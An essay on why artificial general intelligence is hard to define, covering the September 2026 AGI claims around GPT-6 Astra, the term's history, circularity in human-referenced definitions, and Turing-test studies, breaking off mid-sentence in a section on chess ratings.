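# Why AGI is hard to define: human performance as the standard of intelligence, and the recognition of competence beyond it

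## What AGI means and why humans became the standard

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that is competent at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Definitions differ over how wide the range must be and how well the machine must perform, but most use human performance as the standard and require an AGI to match or exceed it. In September 2026 two executives announced that such a machine existed.

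On September 3 OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a news report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X, without qualification, that AGI had arrived. Nvidia had sold the chips on which OpenAI trained Astra and had invested $30 billion in the company in February, The Next Web noted in *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Huang had already announced AGI once that year, citing the popularity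 of AI agents such as OpenClaw, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf (TechSpot, 2026).

The AGI Society, a research organisation with its own conference and journal, replied on September 10 in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man had given a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. The Next Web, however, reported that Brockman had relied on OpenAI's own phrase, systems generally smarter than humans, but that phrase does not include a test.

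So the Society compared Astra with the tests researchers had proposed over the previous 76 years. Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950 tests whether a judge can tell a machine's conversation from a person's. Nils Nilsson's employment test requires a machine to do ordinary human jobs, and the coffee test, usually credited to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires it to walk into a stranger's kitchen and make a cup of coffee. The researchers Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage had drawn up ten very different tasks and said that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. The Society found no test that the field as a whole accepts, and the evidence on Astra was patchy. The model scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, it scored 62.7% or 99.9%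 depending on the software around it. For Turing's game, the Society had results only from earlier GPT models.

The AGI Society also had to decide which model's abilities it was assessing. Within days of the launch, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Outside experts had not yet examined it. According to OpenAI, a stronger internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had then formalised and verified it. Such a proof bears on what OpenAI can build, but it would be a mistake to credit it to the model Brockman and Huang were talking about.

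### From a book title to a company's goal

The earliest known use of the phrase is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), which warned that molecular manufacturing and "advanced artificial general intelligence" could upset the balance between roughly equal military powers. Gubrud meant a system that could replace human brains in running a factory, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle. It did not have to be conscious or work like a brain, but Gubrud still used the human brain as the standard, writing of systems that rival or surpass it in complexity and speed.

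Few researchers noticed the phrase, and it was invented again around 2002, when the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious approaches to AI. Their working title, "Real AI", seemed bound to annoy colleagues, so Goertzel emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the laboratory DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel writes in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that he did not love the name. The obvious alternative was "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil used. But its opposite, "weak AI", was an odd name for a program like Deep Blue, which had beaten the world chess champion, and philosophers already used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether machines have minds.

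The name gave scattered researchers a shared label. Goertzel and Bruce Klein ran a workshop in Bethesda in 2006, and an annual conference followed from 2008. In Muehlhauser's interview *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), Goertzel recalls discovering at the workshop how many researchers wanted to build AGI but kept quiet for fear of damaging their reputations. Not everyone in the field welcomed the label. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* (2024) reports two views of it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell saw it as an attempt to return to the field's original goal of broadly capable, humanlike machines, after years of work on single tasks such as chess. Joanna Bryson, who was doing AI research at the time, thought it insulted everyone else in the field by making their narrower work look frivolous. Some of that narrower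 work later helped advance machine intelligence.

AI laboratories later adopted the term, which had started as a stopgap title for an edited book. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. For some years, the company's agreement with Microsoft also contained a clause that AGI would trigger, which meant lawyers might have to decide what counted as AGI.

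### Why the human level was convenient

Researchers were comparing machines with people before the term "AGI" existed. In 1970, according to Scientific American, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that could read Shakespeare, grease a car, joke, fight and play office politics. He described these machines by listing things people do, without offering a theory of intelligence, and readers can immediately understand what sort of machine he meant.

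Human performance was an attractive standard because it let researchers point to an example of intelligence and postpone the question of what makes it one. Nobody had a definition of intelligence that others would accept, and Legg and Marcus Hutter once collected more than seventy. Turing had met the same problem in 1950. As Brockman recounts in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Turing saw that "intelligent" had no clear meaning and proposed instead a test that a machine passes when people cannot tell it from a person.

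The human level also gave a young field a goal its members could share despite their many disagreements. Goertzel told Muehlhauser that earlier discussions of human-level AI had tended to tie the goal to a particular method, such as logic. Goertzel wanted the conferences open to every approach, and "as capable as a person" suits that purpose because a logician and a neural-network researcher can both aim for it.

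Using humans as the standard does not make the human level a natural boundary, and the people who spread the term "AGI" did not think it was one. "The human level is an arbitrary point," Goertzel says in Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. The early AGI researchers expected machines to surpass it.

The human standard has also narrowed. Minsky's list included greasing a car, but machines continued to handle physical objects poorly, and common definitions of AGI dropped physical tasks. Mitchell told Scientific American that AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then whatever a person can do while sitting at a computer with an internet connection. These definitions still use humans as the standard, but they leave out much of what people do, including much of what has been hardest for machines.

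### Range and level

Generality is the range of tasks a system can handle, which is separate from how well it does each one. Musser takes this distinction from Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google. Discussion in September 2026 mostly conflated the two. A pocket calculator is superhuman, in the sense that it beats every human at a stated task, but it is useless for anything except arithmetic. The first large language models, programs that learn by predicting the next word in a text, were general but weak. A user could ask them about anything, but they could barely produce coherent text.

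Agüera y Arcas concludes that AGI arrived years ago, with those models. He argues that although next-word prediction is a single task, a program cannot do it well without learning grammar and a great deal about the world, and that people can then ask it to do an open-ended range of things. Musser objects that people who lose their language to brain damage can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music, so in humans the other faculties largely do not depend on language. Agüera y Arcas answers that language models have no clean division between language and reasoning. That seems a fair reply about the models, and it means we cannot determine what a machine can do from how human abilities fit together.

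Others in Musser's article still don't consider current AI systems general. Joscha Bach, another of the early AGI researchers, objects that a truly intelligent system would not have to read the entire internet first. His objection concerns how much experience a machine needs to learn, which is separate from how many tasks it can do or how well it does them. Goertzel, who has been using Astra, finds that it does only what he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark.

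A human-referenced definition of AGI, one whose standard is what humans do or score, sets both the range of tasks and the level of performance: the tasks are the ones people can do, and the level is the one people reach. This works well for a machine that is about equally good at everything, but machines have rarely been like that. Moravec's paradox, an observation from 1988, is that what people find easy tends to be hard for machines, and vice versa. For example, computers did difficult sums long before any robot could fold a shirt. A system that is above people on some tasks and below them on others has no single level, so there is no simple yes-or-no answer to whether it is "human-level".

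Claims about a machine's level of ability depend on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. A human baseline is the score that people achieved on the same tasks. Without one, Astra's 57.9% on Terminal-Bench could be far above or far below what a good programmer would manage. ARC-AGI-3 does have a human baseline, provided by ARC Prize, the foundation behind it, and according to the AGI Society, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. A construct is the property that testers want to measure but cannot observe directly, such as reasoning ability. Mitchell's worry about giving machines the bar exam concerns constructs. A person who passes can usually do other things that a lawyer needs to do, whereas a machine with the same score may have reproduced its training data.

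### Why the definition began to matter

For twenty years, the vague definition of AGI did little harm. In 2005, hardly anyone had to say where AGI began, because no machine was close enough for the choice of threshold to affect whether it qualified.

Agüera y Arcas dates the arrival of AGI to the early language models and Brockman to about the time of Astra, while ARC Prize said that it was not claiming AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) shows how such disagreement can arise from the same evidence. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, the paper tests the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against five families of definition. The claim holds under definitions based on task performance. It fails under definitions that require a full human-like profile of abilities, measure how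 efficiently a system learns, or grade capability on a scale. Economic definitions leave it undecided because there is too little evidence about replaced labour.

The systems have moved on since that evidence, and Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, so the individual verdicts should not carry much weight. The finding that the definitions measure different quantities should hold up better. If it does, there is no single threshold for AGI, and a machine can be well past the threshold on one definition and still short of it on another. The machines' progress is also not the only reason for the dispute. Aguilera Briones observes that whoever sets the definition also determines when someone can announce that AGI has arrived, and that valuations and regulation may depend on that timing. These incentives make Huang's two announcements in one year easier to understand, since none of the five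 families of definition counts the popularity of a piece of software.

### Two difficulties with a human standard

Even if everyone agreed on a single definition of AGI based on human performance, two problems would remain. First, the definition may assume what it ought to explain. If a machine counts as generally intelligent when it performs as people do, then people are assumed to be generally intelligent, and the definition does not explain what makes them so. Second, people who look for human signs of competence might miss a machine that is competent in a way unlike ours or at a level above ours.

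Circular definitions of competence and failures to recognize it are separate problems that are easy to confuse. If a chess federation defines a good move as one that a grandmaster would play, grandmasters play good moves by definition, and a beginner learns nothing about what makes a move good. The federation can remove the circularity by defining a good move as one that improves the player's chance of winning. But when an engine gives up its queen for a reason that becomes clear only thirty moves later, grandmasters may still judge the move a blunder under either definition. They would have no trouble recognizing the competence of an engine that plays exactly as they do, even under the circular definition.

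## Is it circular to define intelligence by human performance?

People who accuse human-referenced definitions of AGI of circularity usually have in mind something like this argument:

1. A machine is generally intelligent if it performs as well as humans do on a wide range of cognitive tasks.
2. Humans are the standard because people already regard humans as generally intelligent, and the tasks are ones that people already regard as needing intelligence.
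3. So nobody can choose the standard or the tasks without first judging what is intelligent.
4. A definition of general intelligence should explain what it is without relying on such a judgement.
5. So the proposed definition does not explain what general intelligence is.

The word "circular" covers several complaints here, and some are much better than others.

### The defined word inside the definition

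The oldest definitions of artificial intelligence look circular. In 1955 John McCarthy, who coined the term, wanted machines to act in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. Minsky's 1968 definition referred to things that "would require intelligence if done by man". David Darling's encyclopedia entry *artificial intelligence* gives both definitions. More recent definitions still refer to human intelligence. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects definitions of AGI, including one by Gary Marcus, who defines it as any intelligence that is flexible and general, and about as resourceful and reliable as human intelligence or more so.

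McCarthy and Minsky were describing a field of research, and a reader who can already recognise intelligence in a person can learn from their definitions what the field is for, though the definitions would be useless as accounts of intelligence. Marcus likewise takes intelligence as understood and explains what to add to it to get AGI. McCarthy never claimed to have an account of intelligence that did not refer to humans. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, a set of questions and answers for the general reader, McCarthy (2007) asks whether there is a solid definition of intelligence that does not relate it to humans. He answers "Not yet", because researchers cannot say in general which kinds of computation they want to call intelligent.

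The word "cognitive" can also make a definition of intelligence circular. In February 2026, four researchers at the University of California San Diego announced in *Nature* that AGI had arrived. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) started from a common informal definition of general intelligence as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, the philosopher Edward Feser (2026) replied that "cognitive" tasks are, on one common usage, just those that require intelligence.

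Chen and colleagues can avoid this circularity by listing the tasks, and they do name mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work. The list doesn't mention intelligence, even implicitly, but somebody still has to explain why it includes science and not digestion. If the explanation is that science takes intelligence, the definition is still circular, with one more step. A commenter on the Leiter Reports post *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) thought that the article in effect defined human intelligence as doing assorted tasks that once needed a human. That definition isn't circular, but it would include long division, which clerks used to do by hand and which nobody now takes as a sign of general intelligence. The circularity complaint therefore succeeds against definitions that leave "cognitive" unexplained but fails against a definition with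 an explicit list, though the list needs a defence.

### Tests chosen by the people they rate

Intelligence tests can seem circular in a different way, because testers use people to choose the questions and then use the questions to rate people. In *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, the journalist Walter Lippmann (1922) wrote of the Stanford-Binet test for children, "The children whom the tester is studying select his tests." The tester began by guessing which puzzles called for intelligence. One asked for the meanings of words, and a child who said that pity was "to be sorry for some one" passed, while a child who said "to help" failed. The tester then tried the puzzles on children of different ages. If about 60% of twelve-year-olds could do a puzzle and only 20% of eleven-year-olds could, it went into the test for twelve-year-olds.

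Some of this circularity is harmless. Somebody has to set the scale, and if a tester sets it by the scores of twelve-year-olds, a typical twelve-year-old has a mental age of twelve by definition. The mistake is to treat such numbers as discoveries about how clever people are. After the First World War, army psychologists reported that the average American had a mental age of about fourteen, which alarmed many people. The psychologist Edwin Boring pointed out in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923) that, measured the same way by height, the average American would be twenty, about the age when people stop growing. The army's figure was likewise the age at which test scores stop improving.

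Lippmann's more serious doubt was whether the puzzles measured intelligence at all. He thought the only way to find out was to compare the results with those of other intelligence tests, and other testers had also begun by guessing.

Boring accepted the starting point. "Intelligence is what the tests test," he wrote, in a sentence that became famous, but he meant it to hold only until further observation allowed psychologists to extend it. Their method was correlation. People who do well on one test tend to do well on others, and psychologists explained the overlap by a common factor that every test draws on, together with some special ability of its own. A researcher can then take an achievement outside the tests and see how closely it varies with the scores. (Boring read a correlation of 60% as meaning that a capacity was 60% intelligence. A modern statistician would square the figure and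 say that the two share 36% of their variation.)

For people, this avoids the circularity, because the outside correlations could turn out to be low. Boring mentions competent army surgeons who scored badly, and explains that they had the knowledge and skill but had probably acquired them late. That may be right. But if psychologists explained away every case like this, nothing could count against the tests, and the definition would be circular again.

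Boring also argued that an animal that learns a maze has shown some special ability, and perhaps some of the common factor, but that the maze is not an intelligence test until somebody establishes the correlations. Mitchell's worry about machines and the bar exam is similar, because the correlations that give the exam its meaning come from people, and researchers would have to find them again among machines. The problem with giving human tests to machines is therefore more that their validity is unproven than that they are circular.

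### Intelligent by stipulation

If "generally intelligent" means "as good as humans at a wide range of tasks", then humans are generally intelligent whatever they are like, and no observation could show otherwise. If a disease left every living person with the mental abilities of a three-year-old, people would still be generally intelligent by this definition, since they would be exactly as good as humans. Some mediocre chatbot would also become an AGI without any change to its code.

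That is a good objection to the definition as it stands. One repair is to fix the standard at the level people had reached in a particular year, say 2026, whatever happens to them later. A metal bar kept near Paris set the length of the metre in this way from 1889 to 1960. The philosopher Saul Kripke argued in *Naming and Necessity* that such a bar does not have to be a metre long, since it would have been longer if someone had heated it. People used the bar to pick out a length, and that length then served as a standard even for the bar. Under the repaired definition, the victims of the disease fall below the standard. But nobody could discover that the people of 2026 had lacked general intelligence all along, just as nobody could have measured the bar when it was first adopted and found it too short.

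### Arbitrary, which is different from circular

Angshul Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, objects that people differ in upbringing, schooling, culture and the tools they use, so "performs at the level of a human" has no fixed point of comparison. Majumdar calls human-level intelligence a "sociological comparison", unfit as a definition, and adds that humans are not general in any formal sense. Aguilera Briones raises the more practical worry that someone who wants to announce AGI can choose a favorable group of humans for the comparison, and can enlarge or narrow the set of tasks after the fact.

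Both complaints are fair, but a standard can be arbitrary without being circular. A fairground that admits only people over 1.2 metres tall uses an arbitrary cutoff, but anyone with a tape measure can apply it. Lippmann noted that the foot and the pound were arbitrary too. They work because people know how to isolate length and weight in things as different as soldiers and bricks, and because an office in Washington kept the standard foot and pound. People could fix a human standard in the same way, by stating whose performance counts and on which tasks. This would stop claimants from changing the standard, but it would not show that the standard measures a single property.

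### Humans as a sample

The main reply to the circularity argument is that a definition can depend on earlier judgements about examples. People used the word "gold" for thousands of years without being able to define it. In the 1970s Kripke and Hilary Putnam explained that speakers point to some samples, and the word then applies to whatever has the same underlying nature as those samples, even if nobody yet knows what that nature is. Chemists later found that gold is the element with 79 protons. Pyrite had never been gold, even when everyone mistook it for gold, and a few of the original samples might have turned out to be pyrite.

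Humans can serve as a paradigm case of intelligence, an agreed example that fixes what the word refers to without a list of necessary conditions. "General intelligence" would then mean whatever property of people lets them cope with so many kinds of problem. This definition is not circular, because anyone can identify a human being without using the word "intelligence". It also doesn't guarantee that people have such a property, since investigators might look for one and find nothing that fits.

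Defining a word by pointing to a sample is difficult because the sample has many features. A wedding ring is gold, but it is also yellow, round and expensive, and pointing at it does not show which of these the word "gold" refers to. Chemists settled the question for gold by showing that its atomic structure explains its colour, its density and why it does not rust. Humans have brains made of neurons, but they also have bodies, childhoods, languages and libraries. Nobody has shown which of these explains intelligence in the way that atomic structure explains the properties of gold.

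Feser makes this point against Chen and colleagues. He argues that defining general intelligence by ability in mathematics, language and science is like defining water as a clear liquid, because it lists consequences of intelligence and leaves out the essence they follow from. He takes that essence to be the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another. He adds that immaturity or brain damage can prevent someone from doing mathematics, as one would expect if mathematical ability were only a consequence. A commenter on his post noticed that brain damage can also stop a person from forming concepts and reasoning, so this does not distinguish the essence from its consequences. Feser's account needs more support, but he is right to ask why a definition should prefer some features over others.

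The samples might also turn out to have no single nature. *Turing cycles*, a blog post about the *Nature* article, describes human-level intelligence as a "grab bag of abilities". Putnam discussed a similar case, jade, which turned out to be two different substances, jadeite and nephrite, that look much alike. If human intelligence is like jade, a machine might have one ingredient and lack another, and we couldn't say whether it was intelligent without specifying which ingredient we meant.

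One can also choose the relevant feature so that machines fail automatically. If intelligence requires living brain tissue, no computer can be intelligent, and experiments are pointless. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) want to keep the question empirical, so they set aside what a system is made of and compare algorithms, the step-by-step procedures it uses to get its results. This seems sensible to anyone who wants to leave the question open, but it is already a decision about which features of the sample count.

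### How thermometry escaped its circle

The philosopher Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) is a history of people who started from a human standard and ended up correcting it. The early makers of thermometers also faced a circular problem. They wanted to know the temperature, T, but could see only the height of a liquid in a tube, h, so they needed a rule, T = f(h), to convert one to the other. To check the rule, they would have had to compare its results with true temperatures, which they could learn only from a thermometer they already trusted. Lippmann's doubt about the Stanford-Binet test has the same form, with the test score in place of h and intelligence in place of T.

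The people who developed thermometers started with touch, which gives a rough ordering of warmth. Boiling water feels hotter than a bath, and a bath feels hotter than snow. People make similar rough comparisons of intelligence in everyday life, judging that an adult understands more than a toddler and a good mechanic more than a bad one. They mostly agree on the clear cases without needing a theory.

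Thermoscopes, which came next, were tubes in which air or liquid expanded with heat, but they had no numerical scale. People trusted them at first because they mostly matched how warm things felt, then found them more sensitive and more consistent than touch. Lippmann's testers had reached roughly this stage. They kept the puzzles that older children did better on, because everybody already believed that older children were more capable. The finished test could then rank two children whom a teacher could not tell apart.

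A temperature scale needs fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature. Boiling water was a less reliable fixed point than it first seemed. The instrument-maker George Adams marked two boiling points on a thermometer, eight degrees Fahrenheit apart, one for water beginning to boil and one for water boiling vehemently. Investigators later found that the temperature of the steam was steadier than that of the water. Intelligence testers have used the average adult as a fixed point, and that moved too. According to Boring, psychologists put the average adult's mental age at about sixteen before the war, and the army's testing lowered it to fourteen. The new figure was a better estimate for one population, but it did not give testers a level of difficulty that is the same for every kind of solver. There may be no such level, since long division is hard for a ten-year-old and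 trivial for a calculator.

People first checked thermometers against their own sense of hot and cold, and later used thermometers to correct that sense. A deep cellar feels warm in winter and cool in summer, but a thermometer shows that its temperature hardly changes, and people trust the thermometer with good reason. In the 1840s the physicist Victor Regnault tested whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass diverged at high temperatures, whereas air thermometers agreed closely even when he varied their construction. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then defined temperature through the theory of heat engines, so that it no longer depended on any particular substance. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. Investigators use an imperfect standard to build a better one, then use the better one to correct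 the first.

Tests already correct everyday judgements about people in small ways, as when a teacher who thought a quiet child slow sees the child's score. But no theory has yet replaced human examples as the standard for intelligence, and there are reasons to doubt that one will do so in the way one did for temperature. Temperature is the same property in soup, iron and air. If two of them touch, heat flows until they are equally hot, so a thermometer that works in water can also be used on iron. Mental tests work differently, as McCarthy's example of digit span shows. Digit span is the number of digits a person can repeat back. In children it correlates with other intellectual abilities because of how their minds work, but even a very limited computer can do it perfectly, so a computer's high score is almost no evidence that it has those other abilities.

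McCarthy also denied that intelligence is a single thing. He thought it involves many mechanisms, and that researchers had got computers to carry out only some of them. Temperatures can all be ranked on one scale from cold to hot. If intelligence can't be ranked that way, better instruments will produce several scales, and "human level" will be at a different place on each.

Testing a language model also differs from measuring water's temperature because the model may have seen the test questions in its training data, as a commenter who works in machine learning pointed out on Leiter Reports.

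*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes assuming that AI systems have stable hidden attributes, building measurements of them, and counting consistent and predictive results as evidence that the attributes are real. Scientists came to accept temperature as a real quantity in much the same way. Success would show that the measurements track something stable in machines, but not that people have the same attributes.

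### Human abilities as a search template

Psychologists who study animals have long had to start from the human case, and the philosopher Ali Boyle has proposed a modest way of using it. As Millière and Rathkopf explain it, a human capacity is an "investigative kind", a template that guides researchers' search. A creature can have the capacity without matching the template in every respect. Researchers looking for memory in octopuses, for example, would begin with human memory because they know it best. They might find that an octopus keeps track of places but not of the order of events. They could then divide "memory" into parts and ask whether human memory divides in the same way.

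Millière and Rathkopf expect research on language models to go through many such rounds. In each round, researchers use their ideas about an ability to guide the search for the mechanism behind it, then revise those ideas based on what they learn. The resulting categories may be very different from the human ones they started with.

On this approach the human standard is only provisional, so the circularity does little harm. But researchers might keep revising the concept until it fits whatever machine they have. Feser illustrates the danger with someone who calls a stone intelligent. If told that stones cannot speak or reason, that person can always answer that intelligence need not resemble ours. In thermometry, people could accept an instrument's reading over their own sense of how warm a cellar was, but nobody would have kept an instrument that gave snow a higher temperature than boiling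 water. Revisions of "intelligence" need a similar limit. They should preserve most of the clear judgments, such as that people are intelligent and that stones and pocket calculators are not, and researchers should give a reason for any they change.

### A test case: the claim that AGI already exists

Chen and colleagues use humans as their sample and conclude that today's large language models (LLMs) have general intelligence. The four work in philosophy, linguistics, machine learning and data science, and had discussed the question for a year, according to Erika Johnson, who wrote about the article for the University of California.

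Chen and colleagues admit that any exact threshold would be arbitrary. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarises their argument that people can recognise clear cases without exact boundaries. For example, humans have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator lacks it although it is superhuman at sums. Chen and colleagues then try to separate what intelligence requires from what humans happen to have. Johnson reports that they do not require perfection, mastery of every field, a humanlike architecture or superhuman ability. They rely partly on imaginary cases, arguing that people would call an alien intelligent even if it had no body and communicated by radio, and that intelligence therefore does not require a body.

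This leaves breadth across many domains and depth within them, and they propose three tiers of evidence for these. The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold medals at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few humans ever make. In February 2026 they judged that the leading models had already met the first two. For the first tier, they could cite research by others at their university in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they did the actual humans.

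Chen and colleagues avoid the simplest charge of circularity by using humans as a sample, but in terms of Chang's history they have not got much beyond the thermoscope. They judge the alien by what strikes people as intelligent, much as people first judged heat by touch, and many of the expert-tier tests were designed by people for people. They reply that we also infer other humans' understanding from behaviour, without looking inside their heads. But we know a great deal about what usually accompanies an olympiad medal in a human, and less about what accompanies one in a machine. The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects on similar grounds that what produced an answer is part of the evidence.

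Daniel Story, in the comments on Daily Nous, accused them of changing the standard halfway through. They first define AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. When critics object that some of those tasks involve moving a body, they call the objection anthropocentric. Story points out that their own definition refers to humans. The alien on the radio may well be intelligent, but it does not have AGI in their sense because it lacks motor control.

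Chen and colleagues can answer that a sample fixes what a word refers to without making every feature of the sample a requirement. Someone who learns the word "gold" from wedding rings can consistently deny that gold has to be round. They called the informal definition a starting point, so they are free to correct it. But they still need a reason to treat motor control like the ring's roundness rather than like gold's atomic number, and the alien example is a weak one. Another commenter, Will Conner, noted that it shows at most that something without a body can be intelligent, not that it can be generally intelligent. Correcting the definition also risks misleading readers, who will probably imagine a machine that can do nearly everything a person can when they hear that AGI has arrived.

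Chen and colleagues assume that humans have general intelligence and say that Turing would have assumed it too. They set aside the view that nothing has it as too remote from most discussion of AI. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran doubts the claim about Turing. Turing had an exact idea of universality for computers, in which a universal machine can do whatever any other machine of its type can do if it is given a description of that machine as an extra input. It is not clear that he would have applied this idea to intelligence. Easwaran finds it more natural to read him as thinking of intelligence as behaviour well suited to a range of circumstances, which presumably includes being fast enough. A universal machine generally runs much more slowly than the machine it imitates, so it could be the less intelligent of the two.

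Chen and colleagues do not need Turing's agreement, and one version of their conclusion does not assume that humans are generally intelligent. "Insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too," Chen told Johnson. Someone who thinks that humans lack general intelligence can accept that sentence. It compares people with machines without defining anything, so it cannot be circular. It is also weaker than the claim that AGI exists. To reach that claim, Chen and colleagues have to add the assumption that humans are generally intelligent, which Easwaran asked them to defend.

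The comparison with "individual humans" also differs between the two tiers. A model that meets both has matched an ordinary adult at the Turing-test tier and several different specialists at the other. Almost any literate adult can meet the Turing-test tier, but hardly anyone could win an olympiad medal and also solve PhD-level problems in several fields. Chen and colleagues still count people who could do neither as generally intelligent.

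## Which human standard: likeness, population, tasks and threshold

A definition can use humans as its standard in two ways. It can require a machine to behave so much like a person that nobody can tell the two apart, or to do certain tasks as well as people do, by any means. A machine may meet one requirement and fail the other. A chess engine can beat the world champion without playing like a person, and a chatbot that passes for a teenager may do other tasks badly.

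### Passing for human

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) starts from a parlour game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to cause a mistake. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often. In the now-standard version, a person and a machine each try to convince the interrogator that they are the human. The messages are typed so that looks and voices don't affect the judgment, since Turing saw no point in penalising a machine for its appearance.

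Turing noticed that the imitation game might be unfair to machines, because a machine could lose by doing something that deserves to be called thinking but is "very different from what a man does". He called this objection very strong, but replied that it need not trouble anyone if a machine can in fact play the game well. Passing is therefore evidence of intelligence, but a machine that fails may still be intelligent in some other way. Turing also imagined the reverse game, in which a man pretends to be a machine. The man's slow, inaccurate arithmetic would give him away at once, but nobody would conclude that he could not think.

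Fast and accurate arithmetic would give a machine away just as quickly, so Turing proposed that the machine make deliberate mistakes. In one of his sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and the witness waits about thirty seconds before answering 105621. The correct answer is 105721. Turing doesn't comment on the error, but it shows that the test can reward a machine for doing sums badly.

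The psychologist Robert French thought the problem went far beyond arithmetic. In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), he imagines an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there cannot define flight, so they agree to certify a machine as flying only if they cannot tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Any machine that passes can certainly fly, but helicopters, jets, bats and hummingbirds would all fail. The islanders' test is for flying like a seagull, and French argues that Turing's game is likewise a test for the human intelligence of a particular culture.

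To show how an interrogator could exploit this, French proposed "subcognitive" questions, which draw on the unconscious associations people pick up by living. For example, the interrogator might ask how plausible "Flugly" would be as a child's name for a teddy bear, or as the surname of a glamorous film star. Most English speakers find it sweet for the bear but unsuitable for the star, because it reminds them of "snugly", "cuddly" and "ugly". The interrogator puts dozens of such questions to a sample of people beforehand, then picks as human whichever witness comes closer to their average answers. French thought that a machine would always lose unless it had experienced the world as people do, including falling off bicycles and being scratched by rose thorns.

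That prediction now looks too strong. People's associations leave traces in what they write, and a program trained on enough text can pick up many of them without having had the experiences behind them. But this only makes machines better at imitating people. French's main point was that someone could fail the Flugly questions and still be highly intelligent, as could a visitor from a culture without teddy bears.

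Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran 1,023 rounds of the three-party game with 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. In each round, an interrogator chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then chose which was human. The machines paused before each reply to imitate the time a person takes to read, think and type. Interrogators judged OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time when it had been given a persona, which is the figure Chen and colleagues cited, and 36% of the time when it had not.

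Both versions of the model received instructions to convince the interrogator that it was human, along with the rules and some recent news. The persona added a character, a slightly nerdy nineteen-year-old who likes video games, uses slang, leaves off full stops and mostly answers in fewer than five words. It also specified that the model did not have "expansive world knowledge" and should not pretend to. This extends Turing's tactic of having the machine make deliberate mistakes. The persona doubled GPT-4.5's success without making it more knowledgeable or better at reasoning, so the game measured manner to a large extent.

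The interrogators' behaviour supports this. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. One of their most accurate reasons for judging a witness human was that the witness did not know something. ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, won 23% of its games, and some interrogators judged it human because they thought an AI would not be so rude. GPT-4o, a far more capable model, won 21% when playing without a persona.

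Jones and Bergen conclude that the game tests humanlikeness and is not a direct test of intelligence. They do not attribute the result entirely to tricks, however, because the model had to seem more human than a real person. That does make the game hard, but a perfect imitation would win only half the time, since the interrogator could only guess. Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 in character 73% of the time, so anyone who reversed their verdicts would have identified the human 73% of the time. The model was therefore distinguishable from people, but the interrogators were wrong about which differences to look for.

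Even this test needs a pass mark and a choice of judges. Turing predicted that by about the year 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. If 70% is the pass mark, GPT-4.5 passes without a persona, because interrogators picked the human in 64% of its games without one. Jones and Bergen instead counted a machine as failing if its success rate was significantly below 50%. By that standard, the model without a persona passed with the Prolific workers, who were right 58% of the time, and failed with the undergraduates, who were right 72% of the time. The undergraduates may have done better because they and the human witnesses shared a campus, including its slang and lunch spots.

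### One chess program, many verdicts

Most recent definitions of AGI compare a machine's results with those of humans and don't require the machine to resemble them, so it may do arithmetic as fast as it can. But "as well as humans" is incomplete without a reference population (the people whose performance sets the standard), tasks, conditions and a threshold. Aguilera Briones calls these buried parameters and thinks they largely determine whether a system counts as AGI under a given definition.

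Chess shows how this works, because chess players already have a good measure of ability. In the Elo rating system, a player with rating A can expect to score

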